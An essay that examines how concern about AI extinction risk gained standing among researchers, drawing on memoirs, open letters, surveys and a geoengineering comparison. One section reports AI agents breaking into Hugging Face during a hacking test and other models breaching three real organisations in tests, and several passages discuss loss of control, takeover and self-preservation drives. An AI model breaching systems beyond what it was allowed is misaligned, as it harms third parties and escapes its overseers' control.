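In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger recalls starting a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013 in deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. He was already worried that AI could cause human extinction, and he expected that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, would welcome the replacement of humanity, or wouldn't have thought about it. Most hadn't thought about it. He kept quiet at first because he wasn't sure how people would react. One evening over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

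One of Krueger's supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning, who thought people worried about AI because they read too much science fiction. When Bengio sent the research group an article criticising an open letter about AI, Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers almost everyone he spoke to in that period mocking him. Bengio later became a leading advocate of reducing AI risk.

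If the memoir is accurate, the silence had at least two of the causes discussed earlier. Krueger hid his view because he expected others to ridicule it, and his colleagues had no view on the question. Before he joined the field, he had also assumed, as he wrote in 2023, that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. An information cascade works this way, except that these researchers had mostly never examined the question.

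One participant's memory can establish that ridicule happened in one laboratory and kept at least one student quiet for a while, but not how common this was or whether anyone else there would have worked on AI risk if the subject had been respectable. Krueger was writing more than ten years later and admits that he doesn't remember the conversation over drinks very well. He also has a stake in the story. He says he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, and *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) introduces him as the founding head of Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI.

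The email he reproduces from the discussion is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time. In it he told his colleagues that the study of such risks was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field. In the same exchange, a student raised the subject and got eleven replies from an eminent supervisor, which suggests the subject wasn't simply taboo.

### Famous names and an open letter

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned that creating AI could be both the biggest event in human history and the last. Their newspaper article, *Stephen Hawking*, appeared on 1 May 2014 and was prompted by the film *Transcendence*. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek were physicists, and Stuart Russell was a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard textbook on AI. They presented no new technical result. They listed self-driving cars, a computer's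 victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri as signs of progress, and took the argument about self-improving machines from Good.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. Krueger recalls that it annoyed almost all AI researchers, and thinks they discussed AI risk only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

The famous supporters were less independent of each other than they looked. University of Cambridge (2014) notes that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Häggström (2014), in *Transcendence trailer*, guessed that Tegmark had written an article that a newspaper presented as Hawking's. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* reports that Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were all responding to an initiative by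 Tegmark. That account may be too simple, since Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014. Still, someone who counted each name as a separate judgement would have overestimated the evidence. Coordination made more sense as a way to remove a stigma, because people can dismiss a lone speaker more easily than a group.

In January 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for about 80 people. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and let nobody share a participant's statements without permission. In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) claims that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial.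 CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists early signatories including the president of the main AI society, a research director at Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of two existing research institutes at about $1 million each, so the gift could have funded both for five years. Nearly 300 researchers or teams applied, and 37 teams won a share of the first $7 million. The number of applications might reflect interest that people had been hiding, but researchers also apply for grants on subjects they had never considered before.

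Conn was describing her own employer's success, and the organisers had chosen whom to invite. Signatories also had to endorse so little that someone who thought the risk of extinction absurd could have signed the letter in good conscience. Krueger complained in his email that the list of research priorities published with it lacked a proper sense of urgency, and he suspected that the organisers had left it out deliberately to win wider support.

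According to Slate Star Codex, once Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken out about AI risk, critics replied that no real experts in the field agreed with them. The critics might have objected to any supporter, but it was also reasonable to ask for experts, since Hawking had no particular expertise in AI. Russell did, but Krueger remembers that deep-learning researchers discounted him because his work belonged to an older approach.

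By 2017 people could openly discuss the taboo on raising AI risk. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) describes a popular talk about breaking it. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his study of AI safety from his professor, and who later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. The programme also covered subjects such as job losses, which gave nervous guests a respectable reason to attend. The blog's author thought the conference had convinced everyone that everyone agreed, whether or not they did.

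### Endorsements or better systems?

If embarrassment was the main obstacle, people should have started taking AI risk more seriously after prestigious people endorsed the concern, even without new technical evidence. If they were waiting for evidence, that change should have come after new systems appeared, regardless of who was endorsing the concern.

| Period | New systems | Prestigious endorsements | Change in the question's standing |
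|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AlexNet, a breakthrough in image recognition | Few | Little |
| 2014–15 | Gradual progress | Hawking, Russell, Musk and others | Large |
| 2022–23 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Hinton, Bengio and heads of AI companies | Large |

Evidence from the first two periods favours the stigma explanation. Because of AlexNet, Krueger came to believe in a single afternoon that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away rather than a century, but his colleagues in Montreal, who understood the result better than he did, hadn't connected it with any danger to humanity. If better systems had been driving concern, the people who built them should have worried first. Instead, the most visible warnings of 2014 came mainly from physicists, a philosopher and a businessman. DeepMind's founders were an exception. They had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling their company to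 Google, and Demis Hassabis said they had long held such concerns.

The comparison has several weaknesses. People may have needed two years to absorb what AlexNet meant. Scientific American mentioned the famous names in 2015 but also said that robots, drones and self-driving cars had improved noticeably over the previous three years. Bostrom's book also gave researchers a long argument that many had never seen, and it may have persuaded some of them. If so, famous supporters would have mattered mainly because they got people to read it.

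AI Watch, a database of people and organisations working on AI safety, gives a rough count of new positions: 192 in 2013, 257 in 2014, 359 in 2015 and 627 in 2016. The 75% jump in 2016 fits the new money and respectability, but DeepMind's AlphaGo also beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that year. The database is probably incomplete, because it shows fewer new positions in 2023 than in 2016, although interest had grown a great deal.

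Endorsements probably made AI risk respectable some years earlier than advances in AI alone would have. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Grace wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that AI risk was no longer a fringe worry. She added that we can't tell from quotations by prominent people how many researchers agree with them. Respectability also changed behaviour less than one might expect. Krueger remembers strangers at conferences in about 2016 politely accepting his subject as one speciality among others but showing no interest in whether their own work might be dangerous.

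### Solar geoengineering before and after Crutzen

Solar geoengineering offers a comparison from climate science in which no new technology appeared. It means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested it in the 1970s. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo produced such particles and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or so.

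Most climate scientists continued to avoid the subject, many because they feared it would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued in the 1990s that it would be a cheaper answer to warming. A climate scientist who raised it therefore risked sounding like an opponent of cutting emissions, much as Loury's liberal university presidents risked sounding indifferent to racism.

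In 2006 Paul Crutzen published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* that called for research on geoengineering. He had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, and his concern for the atmosphere was not in doubt. Some colleagues still opposed publication. In a commentary in the same issue, Mark Lawrence, who thought scientists should be free to discuss the idea, wrote that the research community as a whole did not condone such work. Publications on geoengineering then increased quickly, and in 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a major report on it.

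Crutzen's main physical evidence was the eruption of Pinatubo 15 years earlier, so better evidence explains little of the change. He also argued that efforts to cut emissions had failed, which made research more useful no matter who proposed it. But those efforts had been failing for many years, so his endorsement better explains why the increase was sudden. Teller was famous too, but his support had no such effect, presumably because it confirmed what people already suspected about the idea's supporters.

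Crutzen made it easier to publish on solar geoengineering, but outdoor experiments stayed controversial. A Harvard team planned to test a balloon in Sweden in 2021, without releasing any particles, but called off the flight after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. The team abandoned the project in 2024.

Hawking was eminent but worked outside AI, whereas Crutzen was a leading expert on the atmosphere. Geoffrey Hinton is a closer match to Crutzen because he helped invent deep learning, but by the time he spoke out, AI systems had also changed.

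### Why 2023 settles little

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. About a week later, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it. Hinton resigned from Google in May, and *Can Humanity Survive AI* reports that he did so to speak more freely about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reports more than 350 signatories, including Hinton, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

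*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) credits ChatGPT with moving the fear of an AI takeover from films into sober discussion almost immediately, months before the statement. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Narayanan and Howard, 2023) criticised the statement but agreed that extinction risk had gone mainstream that year, and noted that AI capabilities had also advanced sharply.

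New AI systems may not have been enough to make governments take the risk seriously. Krueger describes the White House press secretary struggling not to laugh when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. GPT-4 and the pause letter were already out. By the end of May, the British prime minister's office and a White House document on AI had both referred to the risk. No system of comparable importance appeared in between, but Hinton resigned from Google. But one official's reaction is weak evidence of what the government thought, and two months is a short time to absorb what GPT-4 could do.

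Prestige and the capability of new AI systems may also have worked together to make people take the risk seriously. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer thought so. The new systems changed his mind, and his standing then made the danger easier for others to take seriously. To tell how much each mattered, we would need to know when particular people changed their minds and whether they had tried the systems first.

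Signatures on open letters are weak evidence of belief. A list of signatures leaves out everyone who declined or never saw the letter, yet AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* infers from such letters that AI leaders widely agree that the extinction risk deserves to be taken seriously. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the May statement, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he should learn not to sign group statements. Private surveys are a better guide to what researchers believe.

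Some sceptics were unimpressed when prominent scientists began to support fears about AI. *Existential Risk?*, a letter from Ng's education company deeplearning.ai, acknowledged this support but compared the fears to earlier panics about novels, lifts and cars. People do panic about new technology, but this doesn't show whether a particular technology is dangerous.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. About 700 agents took part. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

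Also in July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Future of Life Institute's newsletter of 1 August 2026 reports that more than 1,000 had asked for an option to slow down. The attack may have prompted many of them to sign, though anyone who signed before Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July was probably not reacting to it. Employees may also have felt safer signing once hundreds of colleagues had.

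On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

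The order of events suggests that the incidents mattered more than Amodei's prestige. OpenAI had already announced in August, after the attack, that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The people who endorsed the essay were not new to the cause either. Altman had signed the 2023 statement, and Musk had paid for the research grants in 2015. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the question's standing had changed. Altman's promise is stronger evidence than Musk's post, because letting outsiders inspect a company is a bigger sacrifice than praising a rival. Zuckerberg and Trump also had high status, so people who followed prestige alone could have followed either side.

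Some people say the attack changed their minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but doing little about them, because the danger didn't feel real until the attack. This is one person's account, from a forum whose readers already took AI risk seriously. Newport's *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* concludes from the same attack that people should expect more trouble with hacking, not a catastrophe. The attack was new evidence, but people interpreted it in light of what they already believed about AI.

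Warning about extinction could still invite ridicule. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Fortune (2026) complained that he had produced no screenshots, emails or specific examples, and quoted a reality television star to make the point. Two days later Amodei, who had far more standing, won public support from two of his rivals. The different reactions seem to reflect who was speaking, but the two men also said different things. Amodei had set out three steps, while Fortune objected that Coxon had proposed no law or new approach.

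## Do AI researchers say in public what they think in private?

According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote in his warning that many executives and senior researchers among his colleagues phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, the public debate understates how worried the people building AI are. But he also says, in a fuller extract in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed what is at stake, so by his account some of the calm is real. Finding out how common each case is would require learning what researchers think when they can't be held to what they say.

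### Detecting a hidden view

The most direct way to test whether researchers say in public what they think in private is to ask the same question under two conditions. An investigator divides a random sample in half, promises one half anonymity and tells the other half that she will publish their names with their answers. The two halves should hold similar views, so a gap between their answers shows the effect of publicity. The method fails if people don't trust the promise of anonymity, and they may doubt it if they have to give their employer, seniority and subfield, which together could identify them. People may also drop out when they learn that their names will be published, especially if they have views to hide.

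Another method is to ask people to estimate their colleagues' views, as in the Princeton surveys about drinking. This can detect pluralistic ignorance, but it can't show that anyone is hiding their views.

A list experiment protects people who don't trust a promise of anonymity. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, such as "I refereed a paper last month", and reports only how many are true. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think AI could cause human extinction". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.3, about 40% of people hold the sensitive view, but nobody can tell which people do, except for anyone who reports that all five statements are true.

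List experiments are less precise than direct questions. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and the number of statements they agree with typically varies by about one. An estimate of 40% would then have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points if the same people answered a direct question. If one in ten researchers were hiding their concern, a list experiment of that size could easily fail to detect it. Surveys of AI researchers have mostly relied on direct questions.

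### What language researchers thought of each other in 2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. They asked respondents for their own views and for guesses about everyone else's, partly because a young researcher may avoid a topic she thinks important if she believes the community doesn't value it.

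Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers. Respondents could define AGI for themselves, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Similarly, 57% thought recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, and 36% found it plausible that AI systems' decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

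Respondents guessed fairly accurately that their colleagues were divided about AGI. They were much less accurate on some other subjects:

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods, scaled up, could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
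| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| The field should make more use of other disciplines | 82% | 53% |

NLP researchers overestimated their colleagues' support for building ever larger models and underestimated discontent with how the field was working. But they also underestimated how many colleagues thought NLP was good for the world, so the errors didn't all favour one camp. People who felt completely confident in their guesses were off by 21 points on average, a little worse than those who felt slightly confident.

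Some of these errors may come from people who had no idea and guessed about half, which is too high for an unpopular view and too low for a popular one. This can't explain all of the errors, because half of respondents thought some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure, and the average guess was still at least 12 points too low. The guesses about AGI were accurate, and the survey found no sign that NLP researchers wrongly believed themselves alone in caring about it. But this is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the true figures were close to half, so people with no idea would also have guessed about right.

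Only about 5% of eligible people, 327 in all, took the survey. Americans were heavily overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Some respondents objected to the comparison with nuclear war and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% understates how many were seriously concerned.

### A dispute about wording in 2016

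In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, which he defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 193 fellows, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni added the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% thought it was beyond the foreseeable future.

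Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", though he was one of the most prominent scientists warning about the danger. They cited an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which more than half of respondents gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

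That survey also had weaknesses. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which reports answers collected in 2012 and 2013, reproduces the letter sent to the 100 most cited people in the field. In it, Müller and Bostrom promised anonymity and urged people to answer even if they thought the exercise futile, because the results would reflect the field only if nearly everyone took part. Only 29 of the 100 did. The letter also mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle includes the word "dangers", so recipients could guess what interested him.

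The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can expect superintelligence in 40 years and also think it might go badly. Etzioni's result was relevant to how urgent the problem was, but his headline was about whether experts saw superintelligence as a threat, which he hadn't asked them.

### What more recent surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

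The main question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording from the previous round. The question covers more than extinction and sets no deadline. The median answer was 5% in 2023 and 10% a year later, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

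The doubling of the median makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few change their minds. Across three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures; 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

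Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made people underrate its method. The low response rate is still a problem. If one researcher in ten is worried and puts the risk at 50%, and the rest put it at 5%, the true average is 9.5%. But if a quarter of the worried researchers reply and only 8% of the others do, the survey's average will be about 17%. Selection could also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

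Self-selected groups can differ widely from the researchers surveyed. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, and their average was 50.5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 round, drew on 2,778 published researchers.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed. Most were academics, and 9% were AI safety researchers, mainly from a fellowship he also belonged to. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A journalist could use the same survey to report either that the field is worried or that it is dismissive.

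Field traces much of the disagreement to whether people see AI as a tool that they control or as an agent that they may not control. Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek things like self-preservation. Respondents who were more familiar with the term were somewhat less likely to say that people overstate the risks.

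Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But worried people have more reason to read about safety, and knowing the jargon partly shows which community someone belongs to. Field also gave respondents a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and found no significant difference in how their views changed. Reading one excerpt is a weak test of his explanation, but the result doesn't support it. If the two pictures are sincere, though, hidden views aren't needed to explain much of the public disagreement about AI risk.

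### Why open and closed questions disagree

Extinction can look like a less common worry when surveys ask people to name their concerns than when surveys ask how likely it is, partly because a list reminds people of things they wouldn't have mentioned. After the 2008 American presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When given a list, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it unprompted.

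The two kinds of question also measure different things. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still name disinformation as her main concern, because she thinks it is already happening. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a similar result from a small online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but most saw the main dangers in how people use AI.

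A broad question about benefits and risks can also miss researchers' concern about catastrophe. In 2025, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, who were more optimistic than the public about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Researchers can be optimistic in this sense and still take catastrophe seriously. In the NLP survey, 23% of respondents thought both that their field's future impact would be good and that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible.

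Closed questions can exaggerate concern too. Someone who has never thought about extinction still has to enter a number, and 5% may feel like a modest answer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and, for 18 of them, put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The risks aren't independent, and a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, but the experts might have hesitated if asked for the overall chance.

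Open-ended questions are better for finding out what researchers worry about most, and closed questions are better for finding out whether they reject a risk. Neither kind shows whether researchers would say the same thing under their own names.

### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that many people who fear extinction talk about smaller dangers because they want to sound respectable. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years.

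Soares thinks this caution is self-defeating, because listeners take their cue from a speaker who seems ashamed of her view, and they notice when a proposal doesn't fit the danger. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety reports from AI companies. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares asks why the bill's supporters would propose annual paperwork if they really believed that everyone might die. He thinks politicians saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry and suspected the motives behind it.

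His main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for comments, and five praised it strongly. But most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would endorse it publicly. This looks like concealment, though a politician talking to an author may exaggerate her agreement out of politeness, which she would have less reason to do if her answer were anonymous.

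In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader objected that a stronger SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and he couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. He also believed that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that officials had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before some of the advances that people credit for the shift. He recalled thinking that his version of the bill would be less likely to pass but better for the debate, though he admitted this could be hindsight.

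A commenter also objected that apparent cowardice may be honest uncertainty. Someone who puts the risk at 25% may want AI companies to stop and still fear that a badly designed halt would make things worse. The commenter compared such a person to Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime should end but didn't foresee what would replace it. Soares accepts that people should report their real uncertainty. He objects when people who think the situation is reckless don't say so because they disagree about the exact odds.

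A reader of the original thread on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* noticed the same softening in people who had already published a detailed scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone. They often described it afterwards as AI "taking over".

Soares's examples make it plausible that some worried people soften their message, but don't show how many do or that bluntness works better. He concedes that he and a friend who helped draft SB 1047 each took the bill's failure as support for what they already thought. He also advises readers to ask sceptics what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. That may get sceptics to consider the subject, but it relies on deference to prestige and gives them no new reason to think the danger is real.

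### False silence and false alarm

Soares and Coxon describe false silence, in which people sound calmer than they are. The reverse, false alarm, can also happen. In a community that treats concern about extinction as a mark of seriousness, a researcher who puts the risk at 1% might let her colleagues assume a higher figure. An AI company might also benefit if people think its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. What Coxon heard in private is only partly free of these distortions, since people adjust what they say to colleagues as well as to journalists.

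By the autumn of 2026, it was easy to find AI researchers voicing alarm in public. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more.

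Those figures are at or above the median in the anonymous AI Impacts survey, but this doesn't show that the speakers exaggerated. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree to take part and that safety staff are overrepresented. AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less in the venues it recruits from. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity than an interview, because someone feigning concern is less likely to give up a job over it, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the risk.

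None of these surveys tests for false alarm, because none compares anonymous answers with signed answers from the same people or a matched group. In an experiment that did, higher anonymous estimates would point to false silence, and lower ones to false alarm. The investigator would have to report results separately for each community, though. Suppose academics say 5% when they sign and 10% when they don't, while an equal number of safety researchers say 30% when they sign and 25% when they don't. The signed and anonymous answers would both average 17.5%, and it would look as if people gave the same estimates in public and in private.

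## Does concern about one kind of AI risk crowd out another?

A researcher can worry about several risks at once, but time a minister spends on one isn't available for the others. The AI safety and AI ethics research communities compete for that time and for money. AI safety formed largely around severe risks from advanced systems, such as loss of human control, and AI ethics formed around harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and surveillance. Some people in AI ethics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from those existing harms.

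### How one worry could displace another

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial as arguing that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

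*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) describes a broader attack made in 2024 by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the roots of AI safety to the eugenics movement and its ideas about intelligence. Silva also quotes well-known people who put extinction first. Max Tegmark said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of smarter machines replacing us a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

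*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how concern about extinction might distract from other AI risks. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funding follows whatever society declares a priority. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention. A law written with superintelligence in mind may even make other problems worse. For example, limits on releasing models openly might help prevent an uncontrollable system, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues accept some research on extinction risk, but they object to making it a global priority because they think extinction is extremely unlikely. They point out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids for the same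 reason.

The title of the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* sums up the case against crowding out. Someone alarmed by one danger may start to notice others, and a regulator set up to deal with one can take on more. Swoboda and colleagues also think that attention to one risk doesn't always come at the expense of another, but they concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction.

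Arguments about distraction often involve two questions. The first is whether concern about extinction reduces the attention that present harms get, which researchers can study without agreeing on the risk. The second is whether that loss would be a mistake. If the chance of extinction is even a few per cent, moving some attention towards it might correct a distortion, but if Richards and colleagues are right about the probability, doing so would create one.

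### Experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes the public less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

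Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, or how large its impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
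| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, so at the usual 5% threshold three or four would probably have looked significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correcting for this, the fall narrowly missed significance, and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. The result in the first row remained significant after the correction in both experiments, but the result in the second row did so only in February. In June, participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

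These results are fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because participants could rate every danger highly, whereas a committee has to choose which hearing to hold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments don't show how institutions set agendas, award funding and direct regulators. A closer test would have grant officers read one set of headlines or the other, then divide a fixed budget.

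Experts differed on which AI risks concerned them most. When the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* could each pick three main concerns for the next five years, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 24% chose the centralisation of power and 22% chose disinformation.

### Money, laws and conference papers

Crowding out is harder to measure in institutions because they also grow. Suppose a ministry has ten people working on AI, eight of them on present harms. After a public alarm about extinction, it has sixteen, nine of them on present harms. Critics of extinction talk can cite the fall in share from 80% to 56%, and its defenders can cite the rise in number, but measuring crowding out requires knowing how many people the ministry would have put on present harms without the alarm. If it would have put ten, the alarm left one fewer person working on them.

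There was no early sign that concern about extinction reduced funding for work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, three months after the public statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on grants, so any effect on their priorities might have appeared later.

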